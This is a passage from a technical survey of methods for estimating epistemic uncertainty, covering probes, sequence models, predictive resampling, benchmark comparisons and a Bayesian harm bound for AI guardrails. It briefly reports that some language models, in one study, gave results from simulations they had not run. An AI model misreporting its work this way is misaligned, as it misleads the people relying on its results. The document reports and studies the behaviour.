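These tests left out tokens for which the large model's entropy was between the two groups. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy fell from about 85 percent to about 75 percent for one pair of models. The labels also treat epistemic uncertainty as chance when both models share it, because the large model's entropy is high there too. The probe is therefore useful for identifying uncertainty that a larger model would not have, but it understates the epistemic uncertainty the two models share.

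### Newer probes and the problem of ambiguity

Later probes mostly go back to predicting total error, using test questions for which it is a reasonable substitute for excess error. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about meaning. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates whether a model knows enough to answer a query and assumes that its datasets contain negligible ambiguity, which amounts to setting a(x) to 0.

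In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) likewise predict total error on multiple-choice questions. Their probe measures how a model's internal representation changes from layer to layer, for example whether later layers reinforce or oppose earlier ones. They tested nine models on five datasets, training and testing each probe on questions from the same dataset. The score was the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over every number of answers it could keep.

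The probe improved on the model's highest answer probability in 41 of 45 comparisons. The gain was largest where that probability was a poor guide to correctness. On a test of general knowledge, the probe lowered the average error rate from 50.5 to 28.7 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but gave no gain for a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters. The probe clearly improves decisions about when to decline a question, but these improvements rely on the question having one correct option.

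This assumption fails for open-ended questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that when a question has several valid answers, uncertainty scores rise even for correct responses, making them harder to distinguish from mistakes. Ambiguous questions can instead lower the scores, because a model may settle on one interpretation and answer with apparent confidence. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes that most methods for language models estimate correctness, though they are often meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. Its own method, for questions about a given text, aims to measure the epistemic part, so it is one of the attempts to measure excess error.

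Two papers address the missing noise estimate. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives an error predictor information about whether a question is ambiguous and finds that this helps across models and datasets. It still predicts total error, and some of its models need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from the different ways to interpret a question. Estimates based on a model's answers can be wrong because the answers also depend on what the model knows. This method predicts neither total nor excess error. Its output could be a starting point for a(x), but it would need to be converted to the same units as the predicted loss before it could be subtracted.

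DEUP predicts epistemic uncertainty from held-out errors and a separate noise estimate. Probes that predict only correctness use the errors alone, while Ahdritz and colleagues get their information from a larger model. For inputs unlike those with recorded errors, DEUP relies on the assumptions built into its density and variance estimates.

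## Reading uncertainty out of a sequence model

A predictor of excess loss estimates the size of an error but gives no joint prediction. A *sequence model*, which predicts each observation from the earlier ones, gives joint predictions automatically. By the chain rule of probability,

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_τ | y₁, …, y_τ₋₁)

and every factor on the right is an ordinary prediction of one label. This makes sequence models the strongest case for a single network. The objection that one set of weights represents only one hypothesis, and so has no epistemic uncertainty, applies to networks whose prediction for one label can't depend on other labels. A sequence model takes earlier labels as input, so its predictions can change as labels arrive while its weights stay fixed. (Pair prediction is the case of two labels.)

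The simplest example is a rule for coin tosses. After h heads in n tosses, give the next toss a probability of heads of

(h + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any tosses and 2/3 after one head. Two heads in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and a head followed by a tail has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A Bayesian who treats every bias of the coin as equally likely makes the same joint predictions, although the rule has no parameter for the coin's bias and no prior.

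### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is *exchangeable* if its probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations. The coin rule has this property. For example, it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 and heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

De Finetti's theorem states that any exchangeable way of predicting an endless sequence of tosses is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden probability p. There is always some prior π for which

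P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ π(p) dp

For the coin rule, the left side is h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!, and a uniform π gives the same value. The theorem extends to other kinds of outcomes, with a distribution over outcomes in place of p. The converse also holds, as Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. A Bayesian who treats observations as independent given p always produces an exchangeable sequence.

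The sequence must be able to continue forever. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball are exchangeable, but they never match, and no prior over p can guarantee that.

The theorem guarantees that a prior exists, but the prior may not be sensible. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 is exchangeable, but its prior puts all its probability on a fair coin, so the rule would still predict 0.5 after a thousand heads.

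### Predictive resampling

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn this into a procedure for computing epistemic uncertainty. They argue that uncertainty about a parameter comes from missing observations, because anyone who had seen the whole population would know the parameter exactly. Their procedure, *predictive resampling*, fills in the missing observations by simulation:

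1. Draw the next observation from the model's prediction.
2. Add it to the data as if it were real, and update the prediction.
3. Repeat until the imagined dataset is very long, then compute the quantity of interest.
4. Start again from the real data many times, and treat the spread of the results as the posterior.

Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of 8/12. If that imagined toss lands heads, the probability for the following toss rises to 9/13, and if it lands tails, it falls to 8/13. Repeating this process is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn that starts with 8 heads balls and 4 tails balls, and returning each ball with another of its kind. Early draws change the probability a lot and later ones hardly change it, so the probability in each continuation settles at its own limit. Across continuations, the limits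 follow the Beta(8, 4) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.131 and is the Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior.

The case with no real tosses shows why. Each sequence of n tosses with h heads has probability h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(h!(n − h)!) such sequences, so each number of heads from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). The proportion of heads in a long continuation is therefore uniformly distributed, like the prior.

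The continuation has to be long for its final prediction to show the full spread:

| Imagined tosses | Standard deviation of the final prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.124 |
| 1,000 | 0.130 |
| No limit | 0.131 |

Two imagined tosses are enough to calculate the variance. The rule gives two heads in a row a probability of 8/12 × 9/13 = 0.4615, and subtracting (8/12)² leaves a variance of 0.0171, or a standard deviation of 0.131. This works because the covariance of two labels equals the variance of the hidden probability. Finding the shape of the posterior requires longer continuations.

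Without the update in step 2, every imagined toss would use the original probability of 8/12. Every long continuation would then have about 67 percent heads, and the spread would vanish.

Fong and colleagues replace exchangeability with a weaker condition, the *martingale property*, which is that an imagined observation must not change the prediction on average. The coin rule satisfies it, because 8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12. The condition ensures that each continuation settles at a limit and that the limits average to the current prediction. Fong and colleagues call the distribution of these limits the *martingale posterior*. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that it equals the ordinary posterior for exchangeable sequences.

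### Networks trained on many tasks

A network can learn such a rule from examples. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduces *prior-data fitted networks*, which train on artificial datasets drawn from a prior that the designer chooses. For coins, each training step would draw a bias p from the prior, simulate several tosses of that coin and train the network to predict the next toss from the earlier ones. The average log loss across coins is lowest when the network outputs the Bayesian predictive probability. With a uniform prior over p, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If every training coin has two heads or two tails, the probability of heads is 1 after a single head.

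After this training, inference on a new dataset takes one pass through the network. The networks approximated the predictions of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks orders of magnitude faster than standard methods. *Universal priors* (2026) tests how close a trained transformer comes to the exact Bayesian answer in problems where that answer is easy to compute. The experimenters deliberately chose priors under which even the exact Bayesian estimator makes substantial errors. The transformer's outputs were still very close to that estimator's, so it made similar errors.

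*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) proves that the loss on sequences controls the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This is because the log losses of the successive predictions add up to the joint log loss, whereas evidential networks and epinets usually train on a marginal loss. A transformer's predictions aren't automatically exchangeable, because they can depend on the order of its inputs. Ye and Namkoong propose encouraging exchangeability through data augmentation, a regularizer or restrictions on which inputs the network can use for each prediction.

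The training tasks can also come from real records. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* by Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), a language model trains on the answers of many past students, survey respondents or other subjects, with each subject's questions in random order. For a new subject, the model simulates answers to possible questions and picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the others.

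Suppose that half of past students had mastered decimals and got 90 percent of decimal questions right, while the rest got 10 percent right. The model gives a new student a 50 percent chance on each of two such questions. The chance of getting both right is 0.41, so after a correct answer to one, the chance on the other should rise to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The answer to one question gives 0.32 bits of information about the other. If every student guesses between two options on a question, the chance of a correct answer is also 50 percent, but the answer gives 0 bits about other questions. The model can distinguish these cases without an explicit variable for mastery. Wang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed the baselines on a guessing game, opinion polls and student assessment.

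In all these networks, epistemic uncertainty is relative to the training tasks. Suppose every training coin had a bias between 0.4 and 0.6, all equally likely, and someone then tosses a two-headed coin 100 times. Exact Bayesian inference with this prior would estimate the probability of heads at 0.594, with a standard deviation of 0.006, although the true probability is 1. More heads would shrink the standard deviation further, but the estimate could never exceed 0.6. A real network might give a different estimate, since it would rarely or never have trained on such a sequence, but its training gives no reason to expect a better one. Tasks taken from past students are safer than tasks a designer invents, provided that new students resemble past ones.

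### Testing whether language models are Bayesian

A general language model is also a sequence model, and it can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Several researchers have interpreted this *in-context learning* as Bayesian inference. If they are right, predictive resampling would reveal a language model's epistemic uncertainty without further training.

Falck and colleagues tested the interpretation by checking whether the martingale property holds. In their example, a drug trial has outcomes for 50 of its 100 patients, and a language model simulates the rest. If the property fails, the model can give a different prediction for the same patient depending on whether it simulates that patient first or last, even though it has no new evidence.

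Their main experiment had models continue a sequence of 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The checks included whether the average stayed constant along the continuation and whether a generated toss was as strongly related to later tosses as to the next one. Over 25 generated tosses, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, but GPT-4 did not at two of the three biases. Deviations were more frequent over 100 tosses.

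Long continuations are a severe test, because a model with a 1 percent chance per toss of departing from the Bayesian pattern has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on short continuations, but they found clear violations there too. With draws from a bell curve, every model they show except GPT-3.5 failed. In a task that described symptoms and diseases in ordinary language, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

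Falck and colleagues also checked whether epistemic uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as the number of real tosses grew. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. They suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that makes models follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coins.

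### Newer models and explicit beliefs

Later tests mostly ask models to state probabilities. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts which way the model will revise it. A Bayesian's starting belief should not predict this, because any foreseeable revision should already be part of the belief.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an explicit prior over eight invented classes of protein, the probabilities of each experimental result, and the results so far, then asked for the posterior. Without reasoning in text before answering, all five models tested did badly, including ones released in 2026. By the last experiment, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability on average than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models computed the posterior almost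 exactly.

In a harder version where no formula gives the posterior, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with reasoning alone. Models correctly identified the need for a simulation, but then either reported results from one they had not run or made crude approximations. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian answer.

These results show that current models can carry out Bayesian inference when someone supplies the theories and their probabilities, but not that a model's own predictions contain a posterior when nobody supplies them. A guessing game about animals comes closer to testing this, because its reference was built from the model's own probabilities for each answer. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

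De Finetti's theorem also assumes that all the predictions come from one joint distribution. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of logically related events and looked for *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability law allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the cases. When they asked in a single conversation, so that the earlier answers were in context, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

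Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against models' forecasts of stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. This would make it difficult to infer epistemic uncertainty from how predictions change with context, because the changes could come from such details rather than from real information.

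### Why sampled answers mix the two kinds of uncertainty

A common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask the same question many times in separate conversations and see how much the answers vary. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and computes the entropy of the group frequencies.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning removes differences in wording, but the group frequencies still estimate a single predictive distribution, so their entropy measures total uncertainty. Suppose a model answers "heads" half the time and "tails" otherwise when asked to predict a fair coin flip, and "1912" half the time and "1913" otherwise when asked for a date it has learned poorly. Semantic entropy is 1 bit for both questions. Sampling a thousand answers instead of ten estimates this entropy more accurately, but can't separate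 it into aleatoric and epistemic parts, because each answer is sampled independently of the others.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) treats the entropy of 50 to 100 sampled answers as epistemic uncertainty. This is defensible for its multiple-choice questions, which each have one correct option and so leave little room for aleatoric uncertainty. After a model had answered, a simulated user suggested a different, wrong option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched to that option 7 percent of the time if its samples had all agreed and 77 percent of the time otherwise. The effect was much smaller for some models, but it suggests that entropy does reflect missing knowledge on these questions. If a question has several good answers, the same entropy could come from a model that knows them all. Entropy can also be 0 when a model is wrong, if it always gives the same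 wrong answer.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed sampling an answer from the model, adding it to the prompt as a possible answer to the question, and asking the question again. As in pair prediction, the model's prediction should not change if it already matches the correct distribution of answers.

The method leads to a lower bound on the model's error. Let Q be the model's joint distribution over successive answers, with Qᵢ for the i-th answer alone. Suppose that the true answers are independent given the question, so that their joint distribution P is the product of the separate distributions Pᵢ. Then

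KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ Q₁ × … × Qₙ) + Σᵢ KL(Qᵢ ‖ Pᵢ)

This follows from splitting the logarithm of Q/P into the logarithm of Q/(Q₁ × … × Qₙ) plus the logarithms of Qᵢ/Pᵢ, and averaging over Q. The first term averages to the mutual information among the model's answers. The averages of the other terms can't be negative, so the mutual information is a lower bound on the distance from the truth. This bound can be estimated without knowing the truth.

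Suppose the model first answers "1912" or "1913" with equal probability, then repeats whichever answer is in the prompt 90 percent of the time. The mutual information between the two answers is 0.53 bits, so the model's joint distribution is at least that far from the true one. For the fair coin, a good model's second answer would not depend on the first, and the bound would be 0.

A bound of 0 doesn't show that the model is right, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer also scores 0. A positive bound proves that the model's joint distribution is wrong, but the cause may be a tendency to copy. If people are evenly split between two labels for a drawing, a model could correctly give each label a 50 percent chance, yet repeat any label in its prompt 90 percent of the time and score the same 0.53 bits. Language models do change their answers in response to unsupported suggestions.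 In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, models whose samples had all agreed still switched to the user's wrong option 10 to 29 percent of the time, depending on the subject. But the user was pressing them to reconsider, and a neutral list of earlier answers might have less effect.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a related procedure on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They instructed each model to answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers, violating the martingale property, and then stabilized. Starting the list with a few *seed answers*, sampled from the model in the ordinary way, reduced the drift. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones also reduced it.

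The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of common sense. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and 0 is ideal.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

So a stable prediction isn't necessarily a good one. Without seeds, the model settled on predictions that were much less accurate than its ordinary answers. Five seeds restored accuracy but made calibration worse on this test, and Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't guarantee calibration. They scored only the average of the final predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of those predictions across continuations, and these scores don't test whether that spread is the right size.

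It is also unclear what repeated answers to a factual question represent. Predictive resampling assumes that each imagined observation is a new draw from the world, such as another coin toss or another person's label. But a question with one correct option has the same correct answer every time. A Bayesian who was unsure of that answer would imagine one and then keep repeating it. A model that keeps varying its answers may therefore be following the instruction to produce a list.

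A sequence model's information about epistemic uncertainty comes from the distribution of tasks it trained on. The designer of a prior-data fitted network chooses that distribution, while in adaptive elicitation it comes from records of past subjects. A general language model learns from a mixture of texts that nobody selected to serve as a prior, and its training doesn't require its predictions to be exchangeable.

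## Tests that compare the methods

Each family of methods estimates epistemic uncertainty from a different source of information. Manchingal notes that researchers often report mutual information for Bayesian models but variance for ensembles, which makes systematic comparison difficult. Four recent studies use the same tests on several families. They cover ensembles, approximate Bayesian networks, evidential networks, and scores based on distance or predicted loss, but not epinets, hypermodels, pair predictors or sequence models.

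### Nineteen methods on the same photographs

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks with photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For methods that output a second-order distribution, they computed up to fourteen scores and used whichever worked best.

One study tested whether a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things. For each of twelve methods, it ranked photographs by average entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and by mutual information (the epistemic estimate), then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. Using mutual information to choose which photographs to label would therefore select much the same ones as using average entropy.

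Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have learned less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human labellers and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They conclude that the splitting formulas cause the rest. But even the scores chosen to predict human disagreement mostly correlated with it at only 0.37 to 0.46, so the estimates may be noisy and the unavoidable correlation larger than measured.

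The table shows which methods did best on five of the ImageNet tasks.

| Task | Best methods | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting mildly corrupted photographs | Mahalanobis distance | It trained on corruptions of the same severity |
| Predicting human disagreement | No clear winner | Most methods scored about the same |
| Predicting the classifier's mistakes | Evidential and Posterior Networks | They had no advantage at equal accuracy |
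| Declining doubtful photographs | Nearly all about equal | Only Mahalanobis distance did badly |
| Giving calibrated confidence | Laplace approximation and temperature scaling | Both use held-out data for tuning |

Mahalanobis distance, the scaled distance to the class means that Li and colleagues tested, lost its lead when the corruptions became one step more severe. Its score was unrelated to human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing it with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty score because the correlation between the two was only 0.15. But two sets of random numbers would also have a low correlation, so each score must also be shown to measure the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

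DDU came last at detecting corrupted photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675, although it had matched an ensemble in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests. The test images may explain the difference. Mukhoti and colleagues' tests included house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, whereas a slightly blurred photograph of a rabbit keeps most of the rabbit's features. The rankings of methods also varied with the training data. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

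### Changing the data and the noise separately

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that a correlation between the two estimates does not prove failure. If ambiguous photographs are also rare, correct estimates must be correlated. It is also not enough to check that each estimate rises with its own kind of uncertainty, because total uncertainty rises with both and would pass without separating anything.

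They therefore change one kind of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they train on 1 to 100 percent of a dataset. As the data grow, the epistemic estimate should fall and the aleatoric estimate should stay level. In the other, they shuffle the labels of 0 to 100 percent of the examples, which should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic estimate unchanged. The table shows the absolute value of the correlation between each estimate and the error rate. All results are for deep ensembles with the entropy formula.

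| What changes | Estimate | Ideal | CIFAR-10, from scratch | ImageNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Epistemic | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Dataset size | Aleatoric | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | over 0.9 |
| Label noise | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label noise | Epistemic | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 | over 0.9 |

With networks trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate did fairly well on CIFAR-10 and very well on ImageNet. The aleatoric estimate failed on both because it changed with the size of the dataset.

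In de Jong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose as the training data grew, whereas in those of Wimmer and colleagues it mostly fell. Training length may explain the conflict. De Jong and colleagues made more passes through smaller datasets, and training many times on a few examples can lead a network to memorize them and become overconfident. When they kept the number of passes fixed on a toy problem, networks trained on little data underfitted and gave higher estimates of aleatoric uncertainty.

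The two groups also disagree about how label noise should affect epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues expect noise to raise it somewhat, because the boundaries between classes become more complex. Even for a single drawing, the correct effect depends on the formula used to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen 1,000 labels. If 99 percent of them are "rabbit", her posterior variance is 0.000011, and if they are evenly split, it is 0.00025, or 23 times as large. The mutual information is about 0.0007 bits in both cases. The label-noise experiment is therefore fair to mutual information but penalizes variance even when it is correct. This may partly explain why a variance-based epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with label noise on ImageNet.

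de Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining accounts for some of the differences from earlier results. Their pretrained ensemble started every member from the same weights. Its members barely disagreed, and its two estimates were almost completely mixed. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet, but their correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where de Jong and colleagues say the networks trained from scratch. A better explanation is that one study compares individual photographs within a trained model, and the other compares averages over a whole test set between models. Average mutual information can fall properly as data accumulate even if it ranks the photographs almost exactly as average entropy does.

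*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) reports a cleaner separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, using artificial images. As the background noise in the test images increased, the aleatoric estimate rose and the epistemic estimate stayed roughly constant. The 15,000 training images covered all noise levels evenly, so noisy images were no rarer than clear ones, whereas ambiguous photographs are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet. However, a method whose epistemic estimate never changed would also pass this test.

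### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau's test starts from all the inputs for which a model reports the same second-order distribution, with mean m and variance v. Let r be the share of these inputs with a positive label. The model is *epistemically calibrated* if r = m in every such group. An equivalent condition is that a probability φ drawn from the distribution has an average squared distance of v from r, because

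E[(r − φ)²] = (r − m)² + v

and the right side equals v only when r = m.

This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs by m alone. Suppose an ensemble's average probability for "rabbit" is 0.8 on each of two equally common kinds of drawing. Its members agree about one kind, where the true share is 0.9, and disagree about the other, where it is 0.7. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense because the true shares average 0.8, but it fails epistemic calibration because neither kind's share is 0.8.

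However, v cancels out of the condition, so a model can report any variance and still pass if its mean is right. For a fair coin, it could report a variance of 0 or the trick coin's 0.25. The test therefore checks the mean within finer groups, not the size of the spread. Second-order calibration checks that size too, but it requires two labels per input.

Hoarau tested nine methods on compressed CIFAR-10 photographs, divided into ten yes-or-no tasks such as "truck or not". DropConnect, which randomly removes weights, had an error that rounds to 0.00 on every task. Dropout, a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation had errors of at most 0.01, and a random forest had an error of about 0.04. Three methods based on distance or density had errors between 0.05 and 0.15, but they have no second-order distribution, so Hoarau constructed one for them and expected them to do badly. The error is roughly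 a squared gap, so an error of 0.01 can correspond to a mean that is off by 0.1.

Bayesian logistic regression ranked just above the random forest among the six methods suited to the test. Hoarau attributes this ranking to the method's straight decision boundaries. A problem specific to the truck task seems more likely, because the method's error is 0.24 on that task, where its ordinary calibration was also poor, but rounds to 0.00 on nine others.

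### The error that all the networks share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that common methods leave out whole parts of epistemic uncertainty. A prediction can be wrong because of which examples were in the training set, or because of the random starting weights and the order of the data. It can also have a *bias*, an error that remains after averaging over these. Disagreement within a deep ensemble reflects only the starting weights and data order, so it misses the bias.

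For numerical outcomes, the bias can reappear as apparent noise. Suppose a network learns both a prediction f̂ and a noise variance σ̂², while the true mean is f and the true noise variance is σ². For a given f̂, the expected log loss is lowest at

σ̂² = σ² + (f − f̂)²

If σ² is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3, the network's estimate of aleatoric variance is 0.10, of which 0.09 is the squared prediction error.

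One simulation used a known function that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. A deep ensemble failed to learn the oscillations, so its aleatoric estimate on the left was too high, while its epistemic estimate stayed low.

To measure how much predictions actually vary, Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks, with ten random starts on each of 20 new datasets. The networks' predictions form the reference distribution that Jürgens and colleagues proposed for evidential networks. The table compares the variance of this distribution with the epistemic variance estimates from seven methods.

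| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference, and bootstrapping did not help. The last three methods in the table exceed the reference at 100 examples, which contradicts the claim that every method falls below it, made by Jiménez and colleagues. They attribute high values from Bayesian methods to a failure to learn the data. That explanation is plausible for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings from the posterior, because its noise estimate was also about ten times too large.

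The evidential network's variance rose with more data, when it should have fallen, and happened to match the reference at 500 examples. A test at that size alone would have made it look like the best method. (In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty of evidential classifiers, which have a fixed target, stayed almost constant.)

The reference distribution is also incomplete, because it leaves out bias. For example, a network that gives the same answer whatever its training data has a reference variance of 0, and all its error is bias. For squared loss, the complete target is the variance plus the squared bias. Predictors of excess loss try to estimate an individual network's squared error, which averages to this sum. Jiménez and colleagues agree that such methods are robust to bias. For safety-critical uses, they recommend treating other epistemic estimates as lower bounds and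 checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

### Why detecting unfamiliar images is weak evidence

Many methods in this field became known for detecting images from outside the training data. The usual measure, AUROC, depends only on how a method ranks images by uncertainty. Dividing every epistemic variance by 1,000 would leave AUROC unchanged but invalidate any calculation that depends on the size of the variance, such as a bound on the probability of harm.

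An uncertainty estimate can rank inputs well without measuring epistemic uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues withheld one class at a time from training and tested whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates could detect the missing class. They expected the aleatoric estimate to do no better than chance, because the network had learned nothing about noise in that class. But for deep ensembles with the entropy formula, the aleatoric estimate had an average AUROC of 0.743 over four datasets, compared with 0.741 for mutual information, the epistemic estimate. With dropout, the aleatoric estimate did clearly better, at 0.717 against 0.649.

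Corrupted photographs have a further problem, because blur removes information. Some uncertainty about a badly blurred photograph would remain however much the network learned, so a high score could be a correct estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Testing whether a model declines the right questions does not isolate epistemic uncertainty either. As Jiménez and colleagues point out, that task rewards a good estimate of total uncertainty.

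### What a good test requires

To test whether a method reports the right amount of epistemic uncertainty, experimenters need to know the truth, either from artificial data or from many labels per input. They can then compare the reported variance with the actual squared error, as Johnson and colleagues did. They can also compute joint log loss on copies of an input, each with its own new label.

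Tests must vary the number of training examples, because a method can have the right spread at one training set size by accident. With a large real dataset, experimenters can imitate drawing new samples by dividing the data. Jiménez and colleagues split one such dataset into 100 separate parts of about 12,000 examples and trained five networks on each part.

The noise in the test data must also vary. According to *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024), standard image datasets contain essentially no aleatoric uncertainty, so a method that treats all uncertainty as epistemic could do well on them. The paper therefore randomly swaps labels between certain pairs of classes, which makes some classes noisy and leaves others clean. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) instead spreads label noise over all classes and measures the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate for each 1% rise in the aleatoric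 estimate. It also compares end-to-end training with transfer learning, which is useful because the pretrained ensemble did so badly above.

Finally, the test should score inputs near the training data separately from inputs far from it. The scores near the data show whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate, and those far away show whether the prior or the network's extrapolation gives a reasonable spread. The simulation by Jürgens and colleagues comes close to this design but does not vary the noise separately.

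The main obstacle is computation. De Jong and colleagues' full procedure requires the equivalent of 540 training runs for an ensemble of ten networks. For ImageNet, they reduced it to four dataset sizes, four noise levels and ensembles of three networks.

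## Why cautious risk bounds need more than a predictive probability

A guardrail rejects a proposed action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The obvious estimate is the predictive probability, which averages over theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek something stronger, an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, even though that theory is unknown.

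Suppose the members of a committee hold different theories that fit the data equally well, and one member is right but nobody knows who. A vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. But the highest harm probability that any member gives is never lower than the true one. Real theories are not equally plausible, so a practical bound excludes those with too little posterior probability and uses the highest harm probability among the rest.

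The bound would be useful for the *Scientist AI*, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as a system that approximates the Bayesian posterior instead of pursuing goals, possibly with a network that samples and weights candidate theories. It could serve as a guardrail for any AI agent. LawZero, the research organization developing the system, gives "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" as an example of a guardrail question in *The Scientist AI*.

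### A bound for independent observations

Suppose a finite or countable list of theories includes the true theory, i*, which has a prior P(i*) above 0. Under theory i, the proposed action causes harm with probability h(i). D is the data so far.

Proposition 3.3 of Bengio and colleagues adds two assumptions: the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two theories describe the same distribution. Let c be the theory with the largest product P(i | D) · h(i), which is cautious because it combines plausibility with a high risk of harm. The proposition states that, with probability 1, h(c) is always at least h(i*) after some number of observations N.

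The proof starts from a theorem by Doob, which implies that the posterior of the true theory approaches 1. After N observations, it is therefore larger than the posterior of any other theory, and

P(i* | D) · h(c) ≥ P(c | D) · h(c) ≥ P(i* | D) · h(i*)

The left inequality holds because i* has the largest posterior, and the right one because c has the largest product. Dividing by P(i* | D) gives the result.

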